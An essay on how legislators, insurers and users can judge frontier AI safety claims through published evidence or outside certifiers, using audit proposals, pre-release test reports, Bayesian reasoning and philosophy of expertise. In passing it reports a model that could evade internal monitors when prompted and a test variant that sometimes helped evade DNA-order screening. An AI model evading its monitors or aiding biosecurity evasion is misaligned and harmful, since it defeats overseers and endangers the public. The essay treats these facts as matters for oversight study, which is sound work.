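# Public disclosure or expert certifiers: whom to rely on for the safety of frontier AI

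## What disclosure and certification each offer someone who cannot test a model

Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time, make public statements about how safe their products are. Most people who have to act on those statements are non-experts, meaning they cannot judge the technical evidence about a model's safety. Under disclosure, the developer publishes its evidence so that anyone able to understand it can check the company's statements, but non-experts still have to weigh evidence about the model. Under certification, an outside person or body, the certifier, examines the developer's statements, often with access to confidential material, and reports a judgment for others to rely on. Non-experts then have to weigh evidence about the certifier instead.

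### One claim and three people who must judge it

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models. It treated all three as having "High" capability, a category in its own risk framework, in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it had adapted its safeguards to each model "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks". A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The quoted statement is a safety claim, a statement by a developer that can be true or false. It is a loose claim because it doesn't specify how much remaining risk would be too much. A claim that the model refuses every request in a named test, with its public safeguards running, would be much easier to disprove.

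A legislator who reads OpenAI's sentence has to decide whether to regulate the company. An insurer has to decide whether to cover businesses that build on the model, and at what price. An ordinary user may only want to know whether a stranger could do harm with the same product. None of them can settle these questions by trying the model, because its refusal to answer one dangerous question doesn't show how it would respond to others.

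SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, examined the family's flagship model before release. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a refusal rate of 66% on high-risk biological prompts, while the best models on the same test refuse over 90%. This looks to a non-expert like a refutation of OpenAI's claim, and it may be one, but how much it counts against the claim depends on which safeguards were running in the tested version, how closely the prompts resemble what a determined attacker would send, and how much the unrefused answers would have helped. Most legislators, insurers and users can't assess those points as a specialist can, so the refusal rate alone could lead them to trust the model too little or too much.

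In the autumn, the same organisation tested a later OpenAI model, and the results showed how much the version matters. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers received several variants of the model. Some had full production safeguards, one ran without the classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous biology), and one had no biological safeguards at all. An early variant without classifiers refused 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks on orders for synthetic DNA, whereas previous pre-release models had refused every such request. The variants of the same model with production safeguards refused all of them.

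SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported the weakness on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even with the classifiers off, and released the model on 17 November. Anyone relying on the public summary, published on 2 December, would have learned of the weakness two weeks after release. Confidential access let OpenAI address the weakness before release, which a later publication could not have done. However, the updated variant's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks of how the model handles other dangerous requests, because OpenAI knew which test the early variant had failed.

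More people will soon face this kind of judgment. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have voluntarily agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but the pledges set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). No standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*), and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the field's science and independence.

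### The evidence, and who can read it

Tests are only part of the evidence for a safety claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources an auditor might ask a company for, including versions of the model without safeguards, board minutes and casual conversations with employees. The table groups the main kinds.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who usually sees it | What it takes to read it |
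|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | How often one version refused or complied under set conditions | The developer and its evaluators; the public, if either publishes | Knowledge of the version, the prompts and the scoring |
| Logs from real use | What the safeguards did with actual requests | The developer; outsiders by agreement | Data skills, and a way to protect users' privacy |
| Model internals: the weights (the numbers that training sets) and the activity inside the model as it works | Signs of abilities or reasoning that the answers do not reveal | The developer and a few outsiders; anyone, if the weights are downloadable | Research skills that few people have |
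| Internal records: incident reports, decision logs, board minutes | What managers knew, and who approved a release over what objections | Senior staff; outsiders by agreement or legal demand | Experience of organisations, more than of AI |
| Staff testimony | How procedures work in practice, and what nobody wrote down | Whoever the company lets in; regulators or journalists, if an employee goes to them | Skill in interviewing, and protection for the witness |

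Companies generally guard most closely the evidence that a non-expert could follow. For example, a former prosecutor in a legislature can read a decision log as well as most engineers can. Test results reach the public far more often, but they are harder to interpret.

Companies have reasons for the secrecy, some better than others, including trade secrets and the risk that a detailed account of a safeguard can help someone break it. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of their scenarios for biological and nuclear misuse because of this risk. Opening the files would also not be enough by itself. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none. Chiodo thinks auditors need access "to people, primarily".

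The long technical card and short seven-point overview that OpenAI published with its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 give an idea of disclosure at its fullest. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) admits that the new model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to. A legislator can understand that admission and give it some credit because it goes against the company's interest. The full card is much harder to interpret. Many of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) were run on the model without the safeguards that protect the public product, so those scores describe only one layer of protection. Nineteen days after publication, OpenAI revised its scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original test. Few legislators who had studied the original scores would have had reason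 to suspect them.

### What a certifier does, and what it can report

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. SecureBio's evaluation, for example, included benchmarks run by its team and questions its virologists put to the model by hand. An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. It may include evaluations, but an auditor would also want to know who at the company saw the results, what they decided, and whether the model on sale is the one that was tested. A credential is a licence, accreditation or appointment that marks someone as qualified to do such work. It is evidence about the certifier, not about any particular model.

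Certifiers differ considerably in how much they tell the public, and some report raw findings. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, described how it had OpenAI's models try to break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test and warned that the results do not describe the models in public use. The result is one measurement rather than a pass or a fail, so somebody still has to work out what it means for the product.

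An auditor's graded judgment can partly help someone who cannot test a model. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who agrees with a company that its models currently pose low risk. They want every such conclusion to carry an assurance level, a grade for how much the auditor could see and how much the auditor took on the company's word. They propose four levels. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, and the upper two are not yet feasible. An audit report would therefore contain two grades that are easy to confuse, one for the risk and one for the check. "Low risk" at the lowest level means that the auditor found little to worry about in what the company chose to show. At the highest level, it would mean that the auditor reached that conclusion after ruling out significant deception by the company.

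A certifier can also report only that a model passed. The UL mark, which appears on 22 billion products a year after testing against safety standards, is a familiar example of this format. Europe's CE mark looks similar but often rests on less scrutiny, because manufacturers of many products declare compliance themselves and an outside body is involved only where the risk is high. People need no expertise to understand a pass, but it doesn't show how narrowly the product passed or under what conditions. That omission matters more for AI than for a kettle, which stays as it was on the day of the test, because developers keep altering their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose that certificates lapse or drop a grade automatically when the underlying facts change.

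A pass is almost the only result the user can act on. The insurer needs grades, because premiums have to vary with risk. The legislator probably wants the raw findings as well, and a staff member who can explain them.

### Mixed forms

Disclosure and certification can therefore go together, and in practice they usually do. In the most open cases, the certifier publishes its full report. SecureBio did this for GPT-6.2 Astra, including its methods, results and limitations, so that other specialists could find flaws in the work. Non-experts benefit indirectly if those specialists examine the report and speak publicly about any flaws they find.

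More often the public gets a summary, with parts removed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company write the summary and the auditor attest to its fairness, with an arbitrator or a standards body settling disputes over what to cut. Those disputes are likely to be sharp. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish what they found. Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company reserving such a right in its first proposal had already lost the game on safety, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question". That seems right, at least in that a non-expert cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph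 hides a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one, so somebody other than the company has to have seen both versions.

A certifier may instead report in confidence to a regulator, as some laws now provide. The regulator then has the evidence and the power to act on it, and the public has to judge the regulator by what it does or fails to do. The last option is a bare label, which shows the public only a mark and the name of whoever granted it. One audit can produce all of these: a full report for the board and the regulator, a redacted summary for customers, and a label for everyone else.

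Companies can also combine the two approaches by keeping the evidence about the model confidential and publishing the terms of the audit. This puts little burden on companies and suits non-experts rather well. The AEF-1 standard, a set of rules for outside evaluations of AI, requires evaluators to declare conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Its rules also cover the evaluator's identity, limits on access and any restrictions on publishing. An insurer who cannot interpret a refusal rate can still understand why it matters that the company paid for the test and could veto the report.

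Certifiers depend on disclosure. An auditor has little to verify if a company has promised nothing in public. Brundage and colleagues favour transparency requirements partly because these rules force developers to make claims that somebody can check.

### Trust and justified trust

Evidence about what makes people trust a safety claim is often no evidence about what justifies that trust. Brundage and colleagues cite research from several industries in which an audit made a company's claims more credible than self-reporting alone. That finding concerns only whether people believed the claims, so it would be the same if the auditors had been careless without anyone knowing.

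*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) draws a comparison with flying. It argues that passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, laws and institutions behind airline safety, and that the manufacturer's publicity campaigns have little to do with that trust. This perhaps overestimates how much passengers think about those institutions, but it is a much stronger account of why their trust is justified. Many passengers could not name the body that certifies aircraft, and board because other people do and planes seldom crash. The institutions make their confidence reasonable even if they have never thought about them. Passengers may also feel just as safe after the inspectors have stopped doing their job, when that confidence is no longer justified.

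The aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches actual reliability, in the certifier as much as in the model. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* asks that those who assess AI be impartial, competent and professional, and recommends supports such as public registers of members, regular competence tests and published disciplinary outcomes. These might all reassure people, but they justify that reassurance only if the professional body rejects weak applicants and expels bad members. A non-expert can at least ask how often it has done either.

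Even an honest and able certifier can leave people with more confidence than they should have. Financial auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees, which is the absence of fraud, and the narrower task the auditor has agreed to do. Users of frontier AI could easily make the same mistake. Someone who sees that outsiders have audited a model may conclude that the company cannot have hidden anything, even though at the lowest assurance level the auditors have relied heavily on what the company told them.

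## How a non-expert can judge which experts to trust: the philosophical argument

Someone who accepts a certifier's verdict on an AI model believes it on evidence that someone else holds. Philosophers disagree about whether such a belief can be rational, and about how a non-expert, usually called a novice, should choose between experts. Their examples come mostly from courtrooms, clinics and climate science, but most of the reasoning also applies to an insurer reading an audit report.

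### Believing without the evidence

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a layperson with no evidence for a claim can still have good reasons to believe it, provided they have good reasons to believe that an expert has such evidence. The layperson's reasons bear only on whether the expert knows the subject, and they add nothing to the case for the claim itself. A chain of such reliance must therefore end with someone who has the evidence. If an insurer relies on a ratings firm, which relies on an auditor, which relies on the developer's own summary of its tests, the whole chain provides no more evidence about the model than that summary does.

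Hardwig argued that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because a layperson who overrules an expert ends up with a cruder and less tested belief. A layperson may object that a 66% refusal rate looks low, but must let the expert judge the objection. Scientists rely on others in the same way for most of what they use. His example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data.

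A layperson can still reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig noted that such charges count for more when a layperson makes them than when a fellow expert does, because a fellow expert can test the argument. Hardwig offered less guidance for cases where experts disagree. If nobody can rank the experts, the layperson must suspend belief or settle the matter on some basis that isn't rational. Asking other experts for a ranking helps, but it makes the layperson depend on more people.

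Hardwig showed why people should defer to an expert they already recognise, but not how to recognise one. This is where AI certification most needs an answer, because an insurer may have to decide whether to recognise a two-year-old evaluation company as an expert at all.

### Goldman's problem

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice can be justified in trusting one apparent expert over another when the two contradict each other. He called this the novice/2-expert problem. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none worth using, and will not have time to become an expert before deciding. Goldman compared the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was really there and has good eyesight. Goldman asked whether a novice can check intellectual expertise in a similar way.

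Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field, far more than most people have, and the skill to use them to answer new questions. The definition does not include reputation, but someone choosing a certifier sees mainly reputation and has to infer the knowledge and skill. In AI safety, a novice may have to decide between a developer and an outside tester, or between two testers with different results for the same model. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

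Experts' arguments are usually the least useful evidence for a novice deciding whom to trust. Goldman called a statement esoteric if the novice cannot check it from personal knowledge, and exoteric if the novice can. For example, "These prompts resemble what a capable attacker would send" is esoteric for nearly everyone, while "The testers got access 22 days before release" is exoteric, since anyone with the two dates can check it. Most of the premises that matter are esoteric, so a novice can seldom accept a conclusion based on the argument for it.

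Goldman thought that novices could still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never answers, the difference may indicate who knows more. Speed and polish are weaker signs, because a witness can be coached in both. A certifier's silence is also hard to interpret, because a small evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement may be unable to answer a developer whose staff can publish whatever they like. The useful parts of such a dispute are the contradictions that a non-expert can recognize. If the company describes the testers' access as complete but the testers' report lists what they could not see, a legislator can notice the conflict without any training.

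Appraisals come from what Goldman called meta-experts, people able to judge who is an expert. Degrees, accreditations and work experience are standardized appraisals. They reflect agreement with an established authority, which gives credentials to trainees who have mastered its methods and accept what it regards as basic facts. A field can therefore have strict credentials but little real expertise, and Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's attack on the mental health professions as an example. Credentials for AI certifiers are strong evidence only for parts of the work. A doctorate in virology is a good reason to trust someone's questions about viruses, but no credential can yet show much about someone's overall judgment that a model is safe enough, because the field has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit.

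Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI evaluators paid by the company they audit have a similar conflict of interest. Goldman worried more about a bias shared by a whole field, because the novice then gets the same slanted answer from everyone, including the meta-experts. A research community may overstate what its methods can prove in order to attract funds. AI evaluators could easily do this, since all of them, including those who take no money from developers, have an interest in people believing that their tests are informative. An evaluator who says that nobody knows how to test for a certain danger is therefore rather credible, because the admission goes against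 that interest.

### Eclipses and catastrophes

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, but checking an expert's past answers would seem to require the very knowledge that novices lack. His solution is that a statement can be esoteric (novices can't check it) from one position and exoteric (they can) from another, and people's positions change. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only have guessed whether this was true, but one who is in Santa Fe on the day can check by looking up. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, novices can conclude that the astronomer has some special way of knowing, even if they have no idea what it is.

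Novices can also verify expertise through repairs. The owner of a broken air conditioner doesn't know which of many possible repairs will work, but can feel whether the room gets cold. Someone who repeatedly finds the right answer among thousands of wrong ones is unlikely to be just lucky. Once novices have verified a few experts this way, they can reasonably extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

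A certifier's pass is a much harder prediction to check. The certifier is predicting that a disaster will not happen, and a disaster would be rare even if the certifier were wrong. Suppose that an unsound safeguard has a 1% chance each year of leading to a disaster that the public would notice. A year without such a disaster would then follow 99% of mistaken passes and all correct ones, so it is almost worthless as evidence that the certifier was right. A refusal can be just as hard to check, because if the developer responds by changing the model, nobody finds out what the original would have done.

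Smaller failures provide more evidence. If outsiders publish a way around a safeguard a week after a certifier approved it, any insurer can count that against the certifier. Enough such cases would create a usable track record, at least for common and visible weaknesses. A certifier might still do well on those and badly on the slow or hidden dangers that worry people most.

### What a pass is worth

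Goldman used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, to work out how much an expert's opinion should move a novice. Applied to a certifier, it says:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | sound) ÷ P(pass | unsound)

The odds are the probability that the safety claim is sound divided by the probability that it is unsound. P(pass | sound) is the share of sound claims that the certifier passes, and P(pass | unsound) is the share of unsound claims that it passes, called its false-pass rate. Dividing the first share by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a pass supports the safety claim.

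Suppose a non-expert initially gives a claim a 0.70 probability of being sound, which is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. A careful certifier passes 95% of sound claims and 20% of unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.75, so a pass raises the odds to 11.1, or a probability of about 0.92. A lax certifier passes 95% of sound claims and 80% of unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.19, so a pass raises the probability only to about 0.73. These rates are illustrative, and the table varies them.

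| What the non-expert learns | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards, from 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| The careful certifier passes the claim | 4.75 | 0.92 |
| The lax certifier passes it | 1.19 | 0.73 |
| The careful certifier refuses it | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| The lax certifier refuses it | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Two careful certifiers pass it independently | 22.6 | 0.98 |
| Two careful certifiers with overlapping tests pass it | 7.5 | 0.95 |
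| The careful certifier passes it and another body copies the verdict | 4.75 | 0.92 |

The careful and the lax certifier differ only in how they treat unsound claims, so a developer with a sound product would notice no difference between them, and the public would see the same word, "passed", from both. But if 70% of claims are sound, the careful certifier passes about 73% of all the claims it examines and the lax one about 91%. A certifier that publishes its refusals therefore gives novices some evidence of how careful it is, although a high pass rate may also mean that its clients are good or that they fix problems before the final verdict.

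The final belief also depends on the starting belief. Someone who starts at 0.30, perhaps because the developer has made false claims before, reaches only 0.67 after a pass from the careful certifier.

### Copies and second opinions

A worried non-expert will naturally want a second opinion. In the table, an independent certifier of the careful kind takes belief from 0.92 to about 0.98, and a body that copies the verdict adds nothing. Goldman's argument for that difference starts from the likelihood ratio for two experts, X and Y, who both pass a claim. It is X's own ratio multiplied by this one:

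P(Y passes | X passes, sound) ÷ P(Y passes | X passes, unsound)

If Y copies everything X does, both terms equal 1 and Y's agreement does not affect the result. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 80% or 40% of the time, provided that it agrees equally often whether X is right or wrong. Goldman called such a Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. His examples are a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, and a rumour that is no more credible when heard from a fourth person than from the first.

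Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when the claim is sound than when it isn't. Goldman described two ways to meet this condition. Y can investigate independently of X, as when two laboratories run separate experiments. Or Y can study X's reasons, look for objections that X missed, and agree only after answering them. A second AI certifier could likewise design its own tests or check the first certifier's report for flaws. The two certifiers' work would probably overlap partially in most cases. The table assumes that their tests overlap so much that the second would pass 60% of the unsound claims that the first passed. The second certifier's agreement then raises belief in the claim only to 0.95.

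The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices who know nothing about how two experts are connected may assume that the experts are independent. Goldman rejected this default assumption because people in one field often have the same teachers and influences. His view seems right for AI evaluation, a small field in which testers may use the same benchmarks, hire from the same companies and get access to models on similar terms. A second certifier should therefore have to show what it did differently from the first.

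Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, named Goldman's claim the non-independence principle and argued that it is not always true. Coady thinks the formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and finds the examples of gurus and rumours unconvincing. One way the principle can fail is that some people are good at choosing whom to copy.

Suppose an insurer cannot tell whether a certifier is careful or lax and thinks the two equally likely. A pass then raises the insurer's estimate of the probability that the model is safe from 0.70 to about 0.82. The insurer then learns that a large hospital group adopts this certifier's verdicts without checking them, and that groups like it pick a careful certifier three times out of four. The estimate rises to about 0.86, although nobody at the hospital group has looked at the model. Goldman's algebra still holds in this example, but the assumption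 that a blind copier agrees equally often with right and wrong verdicts fails, because careful certifiers attract more copiers and also make fewer bad passes.

Coady ended with a qualified defence of trusting the view that more experts hold, and used the economics of information cascades to explain what Goldman had got right. In a cascade, people who decide one after another copy earlier choices and stop using what they know themselves. If a certifier has fifty customers, only two or three may have investigated it, while the rest signed because they saw others sign. The number of customers is evidence about the certifier only to the extent that they chose it independently, and it is hardly ever evidence about the model.

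### Can ordinary people apply the criteria?

Goldman ended on a mixed note, "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, was more confident. Anderson argued that although democracies must base policies on science that most voters can't judge, voters can judge the scientists. To do this, they need to assess the expertise and honesty of anyone who testifies, as well as what Anderson calls epistemic responsibility, meaning a willingness to answer to other inquirers. They also need to know whether the trustworthy experts agree.

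Anderson ranks people's expertise on eight levels, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to the leaders of the field in question. The weight of their testimony rises most steeply over the top three levels. Conflicts of interest, cherry-picked data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents count against an expert's honesty. Irresponsible experts avoid peer review or keep repeating a claim after others have refuted it. Anderson imagines a sceptic who says no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist replies with a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale, and the sceptic simply repeats the claim. Even a novice who knows nothing about fossils can see that the sceptic has not answered the palaeontologist.

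Anderson tested the criteria on climate change by imagining a citizen with only a high school education and the first few results of a web search. Starting from Wikipedia, the citizen would find a survey of the scientific literature in which 75% of papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming and none rejected it. The citizen would also learn that 97% of actively publishing climatologists agreed, as did 32 national academies of science. A petition on the other side had 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 signers claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth science. Anderson concluded that the criteria were easy to apply.

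Many Americans nevertheless reached the opposite view. In a 2010 poll, 48% thought the seriousness of global warming was exaggerated, up from 30% in 2006. Anderson's explanation is that people are able to judge experts but often not disposed to, partly because they credit experts who share their values. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed participants authors with strong academic credentials. When the authors warned of high climate risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted them as trustworthy experts, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same authors described the risk as low, the figures were 51% and 86%. People could judge an AI certifier's credentials just as selectively, depending on what they already think of technology companies or regulation.

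Some of Anderson's criteria work well for certifiers, since a non-expert can find out whether a certifier publishes its methods, corrects its mistakes and answers its critics. The consensus criterion is hard to apply, because thousands of scientists have studied the same climate for decades, whereas a few outside teams may get only weeks with a new model before the developer replaces it. Anderson advises suspending judgment when there is no consensus, but an insurer who has to quote a premium this week cannot do that. Experts could more realistically agree about methods, for example on whether a certain kind of test predicts how well a safeguard holds up in public use. A non-expert could then at least ask whether a certifier had used accepted methods.

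### The sceptics

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that Goldman and Anderson expect too much of these criteria. Levy agrees that people use the criteria and that they distinguish good experts from bad, but people on the wrong side of a dispute use the criteria too. Climate sceptics can point to well-credentialed scientists, and they accuse the majority of groupthink and of chasing grants. To answer the charge of groupthink, a novice would have to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another, which varies by specialism and takes expertise to judge.

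Levy argues that track records are no better a guide. He gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a car's brake pads. The owner can tell that the new pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, if an AI certifier listed weaknesses and the developer fixed them, the certifier's customer couldn't tell whether they had needed fixing. Levy adds that disputes seldom last when track records are easy to interpret, so track records don't help with the disputes that remain.

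Levy compares the novice to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who passes judgment on questions outside their own field. If such experts are unreliable, a novice judging between specialists should expect to do no better. Levy thinks people can use the criteria only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the leading universities will trust their graduates, and the same reasoning will lead someone who trusts a rival network to follow its experts. Watson (2025) also argues, in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, that the public is not equipped to judge disagreements between experts.

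This objection is serious and probably correct about determined deception. A company that wanted a sham certifier could give it staff with doctorates, a published method and a code of ethics, and most novices would never know. But Levy's examples are disputes that no easy check can settle. Easy checks can settle many choices between certifiers, because one candidate lets the developer veto its reports or has never refused a client. A criterion that excludes only these obvious failures still raises the average quality of the remaining certifiers.

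Extended trust may also be enough for many purposes. An insurer who already has good reason to trust a court, a national statistics office or an aviation regulator can extend that trust to a certifier that such a body has inspected. Levy accepts that this kind of trust isn't groundless. He proposes changing the institutions so that signs of trustworthiness match real reliability. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, he notes, trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules gave buyers other grounds for trust. This supports building certification well and doubting any certifier that has only its own word to vouch for it.

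In *Experts*, Grundmann accepts much of the scepticism about whether novices can identify experts. Track records help only in fields that make checkable predictions, and skill in debate is almost no evidence of expertise. Agreement among experts is strong evidence if they judge independently, but a novice has to know who the experts are before counting them. To avoid this circularity, Grundmann starts with how science selects its members. When science works well, it admits people for training or talent, makes them compete openly and rewards critical thinking. Laypeople can therefore presume that scientists have at least minimal expertise, and then look for agreement among them. They must drop the presumption if they learn, perhaps from journalists, that these procedures have broken down. AI certifiers could earn a similar presumption if someone other than the developers decided who may certify,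 and if outsiders could see how that body decides.

Grundmann also defines an expert as someone who has more evidence than most people, reasons better from it, and is good enough at both to be reliable. Grundmann imagines Max, who can answer any question in mathematics because a brilliant friend tells him the answers. Max is nearly always right, but he is not a mathematician. An auditor who accepts a developer's test results without checking them is in the same position, however well qualified, because the auditor has only the developer's word about that model. Access to a model is therefore part of what makes someone an expert on it, and a non-expert can ask about access more easily than about skill.

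In *Track Records*, Huang raises a different difficulty, which would remain even if everyone could see and check every expert's record. Huang simulated a community of scientists trying to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once a round, and some handle their results more accurately than others. They also listen to the colleagues who have predicted the tosses best so far, giving those opinions more or less weight. Huang compared this community with one whose members work alone.

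Listening to the best performers made the community less accurate over 100 rounds, averaged across 600 runs. It also weakened the link between how sought-after scientists were and how accurate they were. Early success is partly luck, and the lucky scientists spread their errors before anyone can tell luck from skill. By the time the track records are long enough to be informative, opinions have become so similar that no one can use the records to tell good scientists from bad. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone. It also improved, but less, when half of them chose their informants at random.

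Huang's simulation uses a single coin and leaves out most of what scientists do. Huang presents it as a warning and doesn't claim that real communities have failed in this way. A similar model by Bruner and Holman gives more encouraging results. People slowly learn whom to consult, and the most reliable end up observing the world while the rest listen to them. In Huang's own comparison, track records also identified the best scientists well when nobody copied. AI evaluation is at risk because the field is young. An evaluator that found one spectacular flaw early could become the authority whose tests everyone adopts, and certifiers would then agree with one another for reasons that have little to do with the models.

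### When reliance is rational

A non-expert can rely on a certifier without being certain about it. The certifier's opinion should be compared with what the non-expert would conclude alone, which, as Hardwig rightly argued, is often worse than the opinion of a mediocre expert. But the non-expert still needs some reason to think that the certifier examined evidence of its own, including material the developer would have preferred to withhold. Otherwise, the certifier's approval is worth about as much as the developer's own statement.

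A non-expert also needs some basis for estimating a certifier's false-pass rate. A regulator could provide one without waiting for disasters by giving certifiers models with hidden flaws it had planted, and later publishing who found them. Whether a given model contains a flaw would be esoteric during the test and exoteric afterwards, like Goldman's eclipse. The test would need a fairly large number of planted flaws, because a certifier that catches ten out of ten could still have a false-pass rate as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Where no such record exists, a non-expert who is unsure whether a certifier is careful or lax should choose an estimate between those for the two types, as the insurer did with 0.82.

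The certifier's verdict must also depend on the state of the model. If the verdict would have been the same whatever the tests found, because the developer controls it or the certifier copied it from someone else, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence that the model is safe. Non-experts can investigate this by asking who chose the tests, who could stop publication, and what happened the last time the certifier refused to pass a model.

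How reliable the certifier must be depends on the decision the non-expert faces. An insurer that can cancel a policy at a month's notice might reasonably act on a belief of 0.92. A government deciding whether to let a developer release a model's weights publicly might want to be 99% sure that the safeguards will hold, because the weights cannot be recalled. If the government's initial belief is 0.70, a single pass can justify that much confidence only if the certifier's false-pass rate is below about 2.2%. The certifier would have to catch more than 130 planted flaws in a row to demonstrate such a rate.

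## What publishing the evidence can and cannot do for people who cannot interpret it

A new certifier is unlikely to have caught 130 planted flaws in a row, so a government that needs to be 99% sure has reason to want the evidence published as well. Most citizens would not understand the evidence, so the main reason to publish it is that other people could use it on their behalf.

### Why publish what most people cannot read

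A developer that hires a certifier decides who looks at its model, whereas publishing the evidence lets in people the developer would never have thought of hiring or would have preferred to avoid. Suppose a safety report contains an error that any one specialist has a 5% chance of noticing. If two hired specialists read it, the chance that at least one notices is just under 10%. If twenty specialists read the published version, the chance is about 64%. This assumes that readers notice errors independently, which is more plausible for twenty strangers than for colleagues at one firm.

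People who aren't professionals can be useful critics. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, describes activists who accepted medical science but objected to particular practices in AIDS clinical trials. Moore thinks such criticism can improve research even when the critics misunderstand it at first, as long as both sides respond to each other.

Publication also puts claims on record. A developer that tells a certifier in confidence that its safeguards refuse every request in some test can quietly drop the claim when a counterexample turns up. If the claim is public and precise enough to be proved false, anyone who finds a counterexample can refute it. Readers could not have seen that OpenAI corrected its health scores if the original scores had not been public. Non-experts can count a company's retractions without understanding its tests.

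People who bear a risk are also owed the reasons someone else thought it acceptable, whether or not they can check them. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) argues that people disengage when institutions present decisions as settled facts, because they never had a chance to follow the reasoning. This is a good reason to publish how much risk a company accepted, for what benefit, and who decided, but a weak reason to publish raw test logs, which would not explain the decision to most of these people.

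Certifiers need checking too. If a certifier publishes its methods and results, a rival can repeat part of the work, and any disagreement is evidence about how often the certifier passes systems it should fail.

### How a few readers can serve many

Moore points out that people rarely judge experts without help. They rely on "trust proxies", intermediaries who give a matter the attention that most people can't. These may be elected representatives, newspapers, campaign groups, or randomly chosen citizens with time to study the question. The AIDS group ACT UP was a proxy for many patients. It developed real competence, and its interests were closer to the patients' than the researchers' were. A proxy has to know enough about the work to tell good conduct from bad, but doesn't have to be a full expert.

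The arrangement could be cheap for AI. An insurers' association could employ two engineers to read system cards for its members, and a legislature could do the same for its committees. These readers would need rivals with a motive to find fault, which is a problem because many of the people able to read an evaluation work for developers or hope to. They would also need access to the model. An outsider can criticise a published refusal rate but can't reproduce it without the variant that was tested. They would also need a channel the public already trusts. Kahan and colleagues found that, on climate change, people tend to credit experts who share their values, so one proxy will reach only part of the public.

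Almassi (2025), in *Glass Hospitals*, adds that the metaphor of transparency hides the work of interpretation. Even an outside review of experts whom nobody trusts needs trusted auditors to explain its findings. Non-experts therefore still have to rely on someone after disclosure, but they can choose that person themselves. An insurers' association can pick its own engineers to read the evidence, whereas a certifier hired by the company is the company's choice. This is a considerable gain for the insurers when their interests conflict with the company's.

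### The unravelling argument

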